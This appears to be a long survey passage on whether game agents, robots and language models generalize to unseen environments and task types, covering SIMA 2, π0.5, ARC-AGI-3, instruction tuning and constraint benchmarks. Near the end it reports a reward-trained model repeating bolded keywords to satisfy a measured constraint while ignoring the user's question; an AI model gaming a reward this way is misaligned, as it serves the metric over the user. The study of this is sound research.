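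The two games left out of training were ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. The Minecraft test had 50 types of task, each with 15 starting set-ups. SIMA 1 completed only two types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 2 may have completed some types in only a few of their set-ups, so completing 26 of the 50 types doesn't mean it had a 52% success rate.

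Bolton and colleagues also recruited people who played video games but had never tried ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, these newcomers succeeded in about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The researchers conclude that the agent's initial ability is approaching a newcomer's, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly.

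The researchers counted only first attempts because a person learns a game's basics within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 needed further training to improve. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, which Gemini judged, it passed all of them, but by then ASKA was no longer a held-out game.

### What the agent had already read

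"Held-out" in these tests means that the agent's gameplay data contained nothing from the game. Gemini had already learned from text and images, however, and the web has a lot of material about Minecraft. Bolton and colleagues chose the game partly to test how far the agent could use what Gemini had learned about the game's look and vocabulary. An agent told to harvest cobblestone may have learned what cobblestone looks like and which tool it requires, although it has never played Minecraft. If it succeeds, it has done something like stitching, combining facts from text with movements from other games.

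ASKA is a cleaner test because it went on sale in June 2024, in an unfinished version, and much less has been written about it. Still, a language model's pretraining data could include later web pages about the game, and only a search of that data could show whether it does.

General pretraining isn't enough for a model to play games well. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. It's harder to tell how much pretraining contributed to SIMA 2's results. SIMA 1 used a different language model and different data, and wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, so any of these could explain part of the difference between the two agents.

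A "new environment" can differ from the training environments in several ways, and the tests of SIMA 2 mix these differences in different proportions. Two of the tests have no success rates comparable with the others. One uses Genie 3, a Google model that generates scenes to explore from a text description. The other uses The Gunk, a game about cleaning up a planet with a suction device.

| Test | Appearance | Controls and menus | Rules | Goals |
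|---|---|---|---|---|
| New position in a training game | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar kinds |
| Genie 3 scenes | New and photorealistic | Familiar | Mostly familiar | Mostly finding places and things |
| ASKA | New | New menus | Partly new | Mostly familiar kinds |
| The Gunk | New | New tool | Partly new | Some new, such as removing gunk |
| Minecraft | New in play, known from pretraining | New menus | New in play, known from pretraining | Mostly familiar kinds |

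SIMA 2 seems to have had the least trouble when only a world's appearance was new. It could walk to named landmarks in photorealistic scenes, though walking is also the easiest skill to transfer. In The Gunk, it worked out how to use the suction device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, and it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game with step-by-step instructions from a person. It struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in the training games, until it had practised.

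Most of the examples of new instructions are nuisance changes, which alter how a command is expressed but not the action it requires. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 inferred that this meant the red house and went there. It also followed commands in French and in emojis. These instructions require language skills that SIMA 1 lacked.

One demonstration did use a counterfactual change. A user told the agent to do the opposite of every later command, and when the user said "Go right", it went left. A policy that links each phrase to a movement would have gone right. However, the agent combined two models. Gemini Pro processed the user's words and sent its own instructions to SIMA 2, so Gemini Pro may have done all the reversing by sending SIMA 2 an instruction to go left.

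### From one game to its relatives

*Lumine* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent trained on a single game, the fantasy adventure Genshin Impact. The agent started from an open model that processes text and images, and learned from 1,731 hours of human play, 200 hours of play labelled with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. It completed a one-hour mission in a region of the game it had never seen. Without further training, it also completed missions in two other games: 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail.

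An agent that plays another game coherently for five hours can't be replaying a recording. But the games are similar. Wuthering Waves belongs to the same genre as Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same studio as Genshin Impact, although its fights are turn-based. All three usually mark the next objective on the screen, so an agent can make a lot of progress by heading for the marker and following the prompts. This habit is useful and transfers between games, but finishing the main story doesn't test whether a user could send the agent somewhere else.

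Given short instructions, Lumine succeeded more than 80% of the time on tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes. Some of these tasks had unfamiliar objectives, but all of them took place in the game it had trained on.

### Tidying homes that the robot has never entered

After fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 often carried out an old task when instructed to do a new one. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) had tested a different version in unfamiliar homes, with much better results. They trained that version to control a wheeled robot with two arms, using about 400 hours of recordings from some 100 homes and a much larger amount of data from other robots and the web.

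The model works in two steps. It first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates a movement for it:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ the user's command, ℓ̂ the subtask and a the movement. The command affects the movement only through the subtask, so the robot can carry out a long request as a series of short, familiar ones. Training on subtasks also helped by itself, as a version that learned to write subtasks but didn't write them when acting came second among the variants tested.

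Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes absent from its training data, with ten trials for each task in each home. The tasks were putting an item in a drawer, dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket. They report that it succeeded consistently in every home. But all three tasks were in the training data, so only the rooms and the particular objects were new.

The scores also give credit for individual steps, so they are not task completion rates. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four items and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four but placed none in the sink would score 50%.

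A separate test in two unfamiliar kitchens is better evidence of whether the policy follows instructions. The researchers laid out five objects and asked for one, which they placed farther away than the rest. They estimate that a policy unable to understand the command would choose correctly about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.5* (2025), gives results for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data.

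| Training data | Known kinds of object: chose the right one | Known kinds: completed the task | New kinds: chose the right one | New kinds: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Asking for a different object is a counterfactual change, so the full model's choices are good evidence of outcome control, at least over which object to take. The robot only had to put the new kinds of object, such as a funnel and safety goggles, in a drawer, while the figures for known kinds average a drawer test and a sink test, so the new kinds weren't necessarily easier.

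As in Minecraft, "new" has two meanings here. The researchers suspect that the model could recognize kinds of object the robots had never handled because the web data covers a very wide range of objects. Removing that data hardly affected the results for known kinds but lowered success with new kinds by 20 points.

Variety in the training homes seems to matter a great deal. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of different training examples equal. Both tidying and following instructions improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes.

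This may explain why the same kind of model behaved so differently on LIBERO. In 104 locations, "put the dishes in the sink" requires a different path almost every time, the kind of variety that the mirrored demonstrations created artificially. When a counter holds many objects, it is also harder to guess from the scene which one the instruction will name.

Some failures in the new homes look like actions triggered by context. While putting things away, the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times. The sight of the drawer may have prompted the movement each time, but the model also has little memory, so it may have had no record of what it had just done.

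A later model from the company, π0.7, generalized to a new robot body rather than a new home. The Decoder reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success, although the company had no folding data from that robot. The company says that experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on it. The goal was familiar from other robots, but the model had to find new arm movements to achieve it.

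### When nobody states the goal

In all these tests, a user or the game itself indicates what to do. By contrast, ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions and no hint of the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation lists four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it.

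According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. Trying everything therefore earns almost nothing, even if it eventually works.

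The best model scored 0.37% at the launch in March 2026, which ARC Prize revised to 0.50% in its April paper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's Standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. EconoTimes (2026) still gave that figure on 28 October.

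Astra's other score, 99.9%, comes from a harness that preserves more of the model's earlier work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other harness preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with similar settings. Many of the low scores may therefore reflect lost memory, since a model without a record of what each action did has to keep rediscovering the rules.

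The games are less novel than they were at launch because developers now know their format. Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, made less progress on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this pattern if training on similar games had helped, although it doesn't show what Anthropic used. The gap was more extreme at launch, when a hand-written harness got Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

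The rise from under 1% to 62.7% is strong evidence that models have become better at adapting to unfamiliar games. It is much weaker evidence that they pursue whatever outcome a user states, because the aim is always to win in few actions. A model may fail only because it never discovers what counts as winning, and might succeed at once if told. Even when a model works out the goal and wins, the benchmark does not test whether it can pursue a different one.

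With a small change, these games could test whether the stated outcome controls what the model does. The experimenter could take a game the model can win and ask it to reach a different state, such as leaving a piece in a corner where it earns nothing. A model controlled by the stated outcome would leave the piece there, while one that had only learned to win such games would go on to win.

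## Language models on task types held out of instruction tuning

Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in games that it had left out of training. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They leave a whole type of task, such as translation, out of instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each stated as an instruction with its answer. Then they ask the model to do that type of task.

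### Instructions as descriptions of outcomes

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) describes instruction tuning as training on "pairs of instructions and desired outcomes". *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) calls instructions "a versatile way of defining goals" and writes the model as M(I, x) = y, where I is the instruction, x the text to work on and y the answer. This model has the same form as the policy π(a | s, ω) described earlier, with the instruction as the outcome label ω, the text as the state s and the words of the answer as the actions. Training also works the same way, by raising the probability of the recorded answer.

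The analogy with outcome-conditioned policies is loose because an instruction need not describe an end state. "Make this paragraph fit on one line" describes an end state and leaves the method open, but "Delete every second word" prescribes a procedure, which a model can follow without representing the result in advance. A language model's answer is also usually the outcome itself. A robot can choose the right movement and still drop the plate, but a model that writes a correct translation has completed the task.

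The labels can come before or after the behaviour, as in SIMA 2's recordings. In some collections, people read the instructions before writing the answers. In others, researchers wrote instructions to fit existing datasets, which is closer to relabelling. They sometimes also swapped a task's input and output, so that a film review labelled "positive" could teach a model to write a positive review as well as to judge one.

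### Four collections of tasks

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, built a collection called Natural Instructions from nine crowdsourced datasets. They split the instructions given to the workers into separate steps, such as writing a question about a passage or writing a wrong answer to that question, which gave 61 tasks in six categories. They then tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, and scored it from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with the reference answers.

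Their control was a BART tuned on the same tasks without the instructions; they didn't report a score for an untuned BART. On 12 held-out tasks, two from each category, the version with instructions scored 32 and the control 13. When they held out all 13 question-generation tasks, the scores were 17 and 6. In the first test, BART had scored 46 on the two held-out question-generation tasks, with the others still in training. The comparison is rough because the test tasks differ, but it suggests that BART relied heavily on training on closely related tasks.

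Mishra and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger than BART, without tuning it themselves. On the 12 tasks, BART scored 32 and GPT-3 scored 24. When the researchers removed examples of wrong answers from the instructions, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART scored 35.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test performance on a cluster, they trained a separate model on the other clusters. One cluster was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

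A month later, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They also sorted 62 datasets into 12 types, but they trained a single model and held out four types: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. T0 has 11 billion parameters and trained on 39 of the datasets. It outscored its untuned counterpart on all 11 test sets.

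Wang and colleagues built a far larger collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out 12 types, comprising 154 tasks, and removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. Their model, Tk-Instruct, also has 11 billion parameters. It received a definition of each task and two worked examples, which is more help than FLAN or T0 had.

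| Model | Type held out | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART on Natural Instructions | Question generation | 6 (tuned without instructions) | 17 |
| FLAN | Natural language inference | 47.0% | 56.2% |
| T0 | Natural language inference, with three other types | 37.6% | 54.9% |
| Tk-Instruct | 12 types (the 119 English tasks) | 30.2 | 62.0 |

The figures for BART and Tk-Instruct measure overlap in wording. Those for FLAN and T0 are average accuracies on the same five inference datasets, where guessing would score about 37%.

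Some of the gains look large because the untuned models scored so low. T0's untuned counterpart scored close to chance, and Tk-Instruct's scored barely higher than the 28.5 of a program that copied the answer from one of the worked examples. An untuned model may be able to do a task but fail because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request. Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their untuned model prompts written for GPT-3, which suited it better than instructions. Their smaller gain is probably the better estimate of what tuning adds.

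Tuning also helped little on tasks that involve finishing a text, which a language model already learns to do during pretraining on large amounts of text. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, T0's score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Webson and colleagues removed the instruction.

### The number of tasks and the size of the model

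Variety in the training tasks helped in most of these experiments. Mishra and colleagues found that BART improved on unseen tasks as they added training tasks, but only if it received the instructions. Wei and colleagues added task clusters one at a time, and average performance on three held-out clusters was still rising when they reached seven, although the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. Tk-Instruct improved by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of tasks, up to the full 757 English training tasks. Using more than 64 examples per task made little difference.

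The evidence from T0 is less consistent. Webson and colleagues write that performance on all five inference datasets rose when they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and again at 55. Their full results support only the second claim. Between 39 and 49 training datasets, the typical score fell on three of the five inference datasets, including from 81% to 65% on RTE.

The results differ more sharply on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved performance on held-out task types for the two largest models but reduced it for the other three. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

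This threshold does not seem to be general, since T0 gained a lot with 11 billion parameters. Webson and colleagues also report uneven gains with 3 billion. The 3-billion T0 clearly outscored the untuned 11-billion model on five of the 11 test sets and was within a point of it on the other six. Tk-Instruct gives stronger evidence. A version with fewer than 3 billion parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, well above the untuned 11-billion model's 30.2 and about level with a 3-billion version trained on 128 tasks. More varied training can therefore partly make up for a smaller model.

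Webson and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with FLAN. Their model had first learned to fill gaps in text, which often gives better results after tuning, and their instructions varied more in length and style than FLAN's. One instruction, for example, casts the user as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. Nobody tested the two explanations separately.

### How a held-out type can leak

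It is hard to keep a type of task, such as natural language inference, out of training. For example, the premise might be "The ferry runs every day except Sunday" and the hypothesis "The ferry runs on Tuesday". With one of T0's templates, the model must answer yes, maybe or no to whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is. Holding out this type of task means removing every dataset of such pairs from training.

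Other tasks can still teach much of the skill. In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, that is, whether each follows from the other. A model trained on paraphrases could therefore recognize that "Sunday is the only day without a ferry" follows from the premise. It couldn't solve the Tuesday example this way, because the statement about Tuesday doesn't imply the one about the whole week.

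Wei and colleagues removed the paraphrase datasets from instruction tuning whenever they tested inference, but Webson and colleagues kept them. A member of Webson's group had checked two inference datasets by hand and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases, and earlier work had found that training on a paraphrase dataset first made a model worse at the inference dataset RTE. These findings are a reasonable defence of keeping the paraphrase data, though they cover few datasets. The inference gain of Wei and colleagues' model, FLAN, is better evidence that inference can improve without paraphrase data.

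Reading comprehension is more similar to inference. The ferry example becomes a reading question if we call the premise a passage and rephrase the hypothesis as "Does the ferry run on Tuesday?" BoolQ is a dataset of such yes-or-no questions, and FLAN trained on it before its inference test. T0 did not train on BoolQ, but Webson and colleagues concede that other question-answering datasets may contain inference questions, and that they could not inspect them all. The largest version, T0++, trained on the intermediate version's 49 datasets and six more, including BoolQ. It scored higher than the intermediate version on all five inference datasets, rising from 65% to 85% on RTE. We would expect a leak to raise scores, but six datasets of another kind might have raised them too, and most of the rise on RTE recovered the earlier drop from 81%.

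The pretraining text is the other source of leaks. Both groups searched it for passages from the test sets:

- Webson and colleagues found matches for about a third of the premises they checked in one inference dataset, but for only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. In RTE, they found matches for 5% of hypotheses, mostly short facts.
- Wei and colleagues found overlaps for all but 14 of 1,000 examples in one dataset, nearly always in the premise. On RTE, FLAN scored 84.2% on the examples without overlap and 84.1% on the whole set.

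Copied answers therefore explain little of the success on inference. But such a search can find only copied examples, not text that teaches the task in different words. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for question answering. A page that explains which conclusions follow from a statement could likewise serve as training data for inference. FLAN's untuned counterpart scored 73.3% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%, so it had evidently learned something about inference in pretraining.

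Task types held out of instruction tuning are thus new to the model in the sense that Minecraft was new to SIMA 2. The model was never trained to follow instructions for them, but its pretraining data probably contained a lot of relevant text. Instruction tuning may mostly teach the model to recognize which of its abilities an instruction calls for. That would still be a useful form of outcome control, but it is different from learning a new kind of task from its description.

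### Rewriting strings of letters

Zhang and colleagues avoided these leaks by training a small network from scratch on an artificial task. Each input consists of three strings of letters, x, y and z, and the network has to replace the leftmost x in z with y. For example, the rule "an → o" turns "banana" into "boana". If x doesn't occur in z, the network should return z unchanged. The pair x and y is the instruction, and z is the text to edit. Researchers can vary the instruction and the text independently, which is hard with ordinary language.

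Rules of this kind are the steps of Markov algorithms, a model of computation that can express any program as an ordered list of replacements. A network that could apply any rule could in principle execute such a program if something else controlled the order of the rules. The experiments tested only single replacements.

Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at one million examples and varied the number of different rules in it. They tested the network on 100,000 examples with new rules. With fewer than 300 training rules, the network never generalized, even though the training set had more than 3,000 examples of each. With 1,000 or more, it always did, even when each rule appeared in only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules (elsewhere the paper gives 500).

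This is a counterfactual test, because changing the rule changes the correct answer for the same string. A network that ignored the rule would fail unless the rule didn't apply to the string, in which case it would only have to copy its input. Networks trained on few rules learned to copy every time, so they would have scored 50% without following any instructions if half the test consisted of such cases.

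The training rules also had to differ in kind. In one experiment, the strings in the rules followed one of three patterns: repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), a repeated sequence ("abcabc") or a sequence that alternated with its mirror image ("abccbaabc"). A network trained on one pattern could apply new rules with the same pattern and the same number of repetitions, but its accuracy was zero on rules with fewer repetitions or unrestricted strings. Training on the first two patterns together didn't help, but training on all three with more than 500 rules did, and the network could then handle unrestricted strings as well.

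When a few rules supplied most of the training examples, accuracy dropped steeply with 1,000 rules but barely changed with 10,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often x occurred in the training strings. On test strings in which x occurred between one and 20 times, a network trained on 1,000 rules scored 41% if x had occurred only once in each training string, and 94% if the number of occurrences had varied.

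As with Tk-Instruct, adding instructions helped the small network far more than adding examples of each. But the small network improved abruptly, while Tk-Instruct improved gradually. The gradual improvement may consist of many separate jumps across a mixture of real tasks, but that is a guess. The small network's thresholds are specific to that network and its task, so they can't be used to estimate how many instructions a robot or a chatbot needs.

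The study's clean design limits its scope, because every new rule is still a replacement and so tests new instructions only within one familiar type of task. The experiment with patterns comes closest to testing a new type, and there the network failed until its training covered several patterns. The rules also prescribe a procedure, not an end state, so this is the case in which an instruction least resembles an outcome.

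To test whether the finding extends to a pretrained model, Zhang and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a harder version of the task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. None of the words to be replaced in the test appeared in training. When tuned on few instructions, the model again solved only cases where nothing needed replacing, but it improved with more instructions.

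### When the training data is not public

Holding out a type of task requires a complete list of what the model trained on. In 2022, Wang and colleagues lacked such a list for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, and warned that its training data might overlap with their test tasks. Developers also have a reason to stop holding types out, because training on them can raise scores. A version of T0 that trained on HellaSwag scored 86% on it, up from 34%. T0++ trained on three of the four types that T0 had excluded, which left only inference for testing.

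Researchers can instead write tasks that did not exist when the model trained, or keep them private. Webson and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested versions of T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection meant to test novel skills. The T0 models beat a large untuned model on 13 of them. In 2026, researchers tested much more capable models this way with the ARC-AGI-3 games and the private Witness games. Such tests prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but the type of task may still not be new to the model, because its developer may have trained it on similar tasks, as the uneven results of Claude Opus 5 on Witness suggest.

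Reinforcement learning, which developers now often add to supervised tuning, makes instructions more like the outcomes given to an outcome-conditioned policy. Supervised tuning trains a model to reproduce one recorded answer, while reinforcement learning rewards any answer the model produces that a person or program accepts. An instruction can therefore specify a result without specifying how to reach it.

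It is harder to tell how much this helps with unseen task types. InstructGPT, which learned from both demonstrations and human preferences, scored 52.1 on the held-out tasks of Wang and colleagues, compared with 45.0 for GPT-3. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 without reinforcement learning and with a sixteenth as many parameters as InstructGPT, but it had trained on instructions laid out exactly like the test's. Layout can matter a lot. T0, which had trained on shorter instructions in another style, scored only 32.3, barely above an untuned model.

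SIMA 2's gains in ASKA don't settle the question either, because they came from practice in ASKA and so reflect learning rather than transfer. A single score, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, can't be attributed to a particular part of the training. A cleaner experiment would tune two copies of one model on the same tasks, one by imitation and the other by reward, and test both on a task type that neither had practised. The experimenter would still have to check that the better copy was following the instruction. Researchers have tested this by corrupting instructions and by adding new constraints on the output.

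## Whether the instruction determines what a language model does

A model that has learned to follow instructions should do worse when its instructions lose their meaning. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They trained a small, 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and altered either each task's definition or its worked examples.

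### Definitions without meaning

A simplified definition lists only the permitted answers. The original definition for one task is an instruction to read a short story with two possible middles and answer 1 or 2 to pick the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified version is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks in which the model writes free text, Kung and Peng removed the whole definition.

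A copy of the model trained and tested with the simplified definitions did almost as well as one trained and tested with the originals, on both classification and free text. In the same experiment on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, simplifying the definitions lowered the score by only about three points.

In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but made the worked example misleading by giving it an answer of the right form but the wrong content. For instance, the correct answer to "soda : can. water : ?" is "bottle", and a misleading example might give "river". Models trained on misleading examples did about as well as those trained on correct ones when each task had 50 training instances or fewer, and slightly worse when each had 200.

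Tuning taught the models the format of an answer. Before tuning, only 27% of answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. After training on a single instance of each task, 97% were, and accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as picking a permitted label at random (42.6%). Accuracy reached 52% with 200 instances per task, so guessing in the right format could account for about 30 of the 39 points gained.

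Format also explains part of T0's poor score on these tasks. Its accuracy on classification was 34%, below random guessing, but only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose to 51%, above the 47% their small Tk-Instruct reached under the same restriction.

Still, these experiments don't show that the models ignored meaning altogether. Each one altered one source of information and left the other intact. A model that receives "Label: 1. Label: 2." along with two solved stories can work out the task from the stories, and a model with a misleading example still has the definition. The models did use the content of the examples, since misleading ones lowered scores when Kung and Peng introduced them at test time, even for the copy trained on them.

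Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on varied instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, depended more on the definitions. When Kung and Peng tested it on these tasks without further training, simplifying the definitions lowered its score from 44 to 35 on free-text tasks, but only from 45 to 42 on classification tasks. They did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters or models trained on human preferences.

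### A remark about soup stock

Webson and Pavlick (2021) had found something similar two years earlier in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 prompts to put between the two texts in pairs from the inference dataset RTE. With the earlier ferry example, the model would read "The ferry runs every day except Sunday", then one of these prompts, then "The ferry runs on Tuesday".

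| Type of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Proper instruction | "Are we justified in saying that" the second text is true? |
| Misleading instruction | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for long |
| Nothing | The two texts alone |

Models trained on a few labelled examples learned just as fast with an irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt, also did equally well with either. Most models did much worse with no prompt at all.

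The choice of answer words mattered more than the prompt. One small model's accuracy fell by 22 points when "no" meant that the second text follows from the first and "yes" meant that it doesn't. A 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster from a misleading prompt with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog". This agrees with Kung and Peng's finding that their models relied heavily on the set of possible answers.

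The more broadly trained T0++ was more sensitive to the meaning of prompts. Without any examples, it did significantly better with proper instructions than with any of the other types. But it scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. Every text in the dataset is grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

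The high score therefore shows that T0++ failed to follow the instruction. The grammar question is a counterfactual change, but T0++ still judged inference, much as the robots kept executing their old tasks. Two related texts and a choice between yes and no may have been enough to make it do so.

Both studies tested models released in 2023 or earlier, most of them far smaller than current ones, so they can't show whether a current model would make these mistakes. Later tests keep the task clear and add a requirement that the usual answer doesn't meet.

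### Constraints absent from training

IFEval, the most popular test of this kind, has 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences, and uses a short program to check each answer. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters can score above 80%. But developers often train on similar constraints, and Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 model describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

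Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore wrote 58 new constraints, which they attached to requests from real users. They called the resulting test IFBench. Among other things, a model may have to:

- write two statements for every question;
- start each word with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z;
- use only words whose length is a prime number;
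- make each sentence longer than the last by a fixed number of words.

A model's usual reply almost never satisfies such constraints by accident. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. However, the new constraints they chose were challenging. Writing in alphabetical order is harder for anyone than stopping after ten sentences, so the drop in performance reflects difficulty as well as novelty.

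A smaller experiment separated the two better by changing only the numbers in familiar constraints. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Such a model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did at least as well as either. A lower limit is hardly more difficult to understand than a higher one, so this is better evidence that the models had learned something narrower than the constraint's meaning.

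### Rewarding the model for meeting constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded answers for each constraint they satisfied. They trained on IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 more that they wrote. The score of a version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The gain was largest for constraints about words, where success rose from 7% to 48%.

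Not all of this was transfer to new constraints, because the published training and test lists overlap. Both include the constraint that a given keyword must appear at a given position in a given sentence. Other test constraints closely resemble training ones, such as a request for ten palindromes where the training list has a request for one.

Another experiment compared this training with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two recorded answers. Both methods used the same prompts and starting model. On IFEval, the rewarded model scored 89.7% and the preference-trained model 79.7%. On IFBench, they scored 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 prompts. When training started from an earlier version of the model, the gap was again much larger on IFEval (about 9 points) than on IFBench (about 3). Reward therefore helped mainly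 with constraints that the models had been trained on.

It also made some answers worse. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over. It followed the part of the instruction that the reward measured but neglected the user's question.

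The same trade-off appeared on a general test of chat quality, where Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a second reward, from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The chat score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, so most of the improvement on new constraints disappeared.

Newer models do much better on IFBench. Ai2, which developed the test, reported in May 2026 that Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on a broad index of ability. Grok 4.3 ranks first on a newer list, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%.

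Scores tend to be similar within each developer's family of models and don't follow general ability closely. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which runs these tests, suggests that most developers don't specifically train models to follow complex constraints, and that training for coding or tool use does little to help. Scores would also show this pattern if some developers trained on such constraints more than others did. IFBench has been public since 2025, so its constraints may not be new to a model released in 2026.

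### Asking for the opposite of a convention

Some instructions are simple to carry out but conflict with what models usually learn to do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such instructions, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers listed conventions they had observed in instruction-tuning data, such as correct spelling and tidy lists, and wrote prompts that go against them. The table gives the English scores of the best model overall, OpenAI's o3, and the worst, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without extended reasoning.

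| Type | Example | o3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 57% | 27% |
| Intentional textual flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 88% | 14% |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 83% | 76% |
| Unusual formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list or separate paragraphs | 68% | 16% |
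| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 79% | 14% |
| Instructional induction | How far two runners of different speeds go on a 400-metre path | 71% | 38% |
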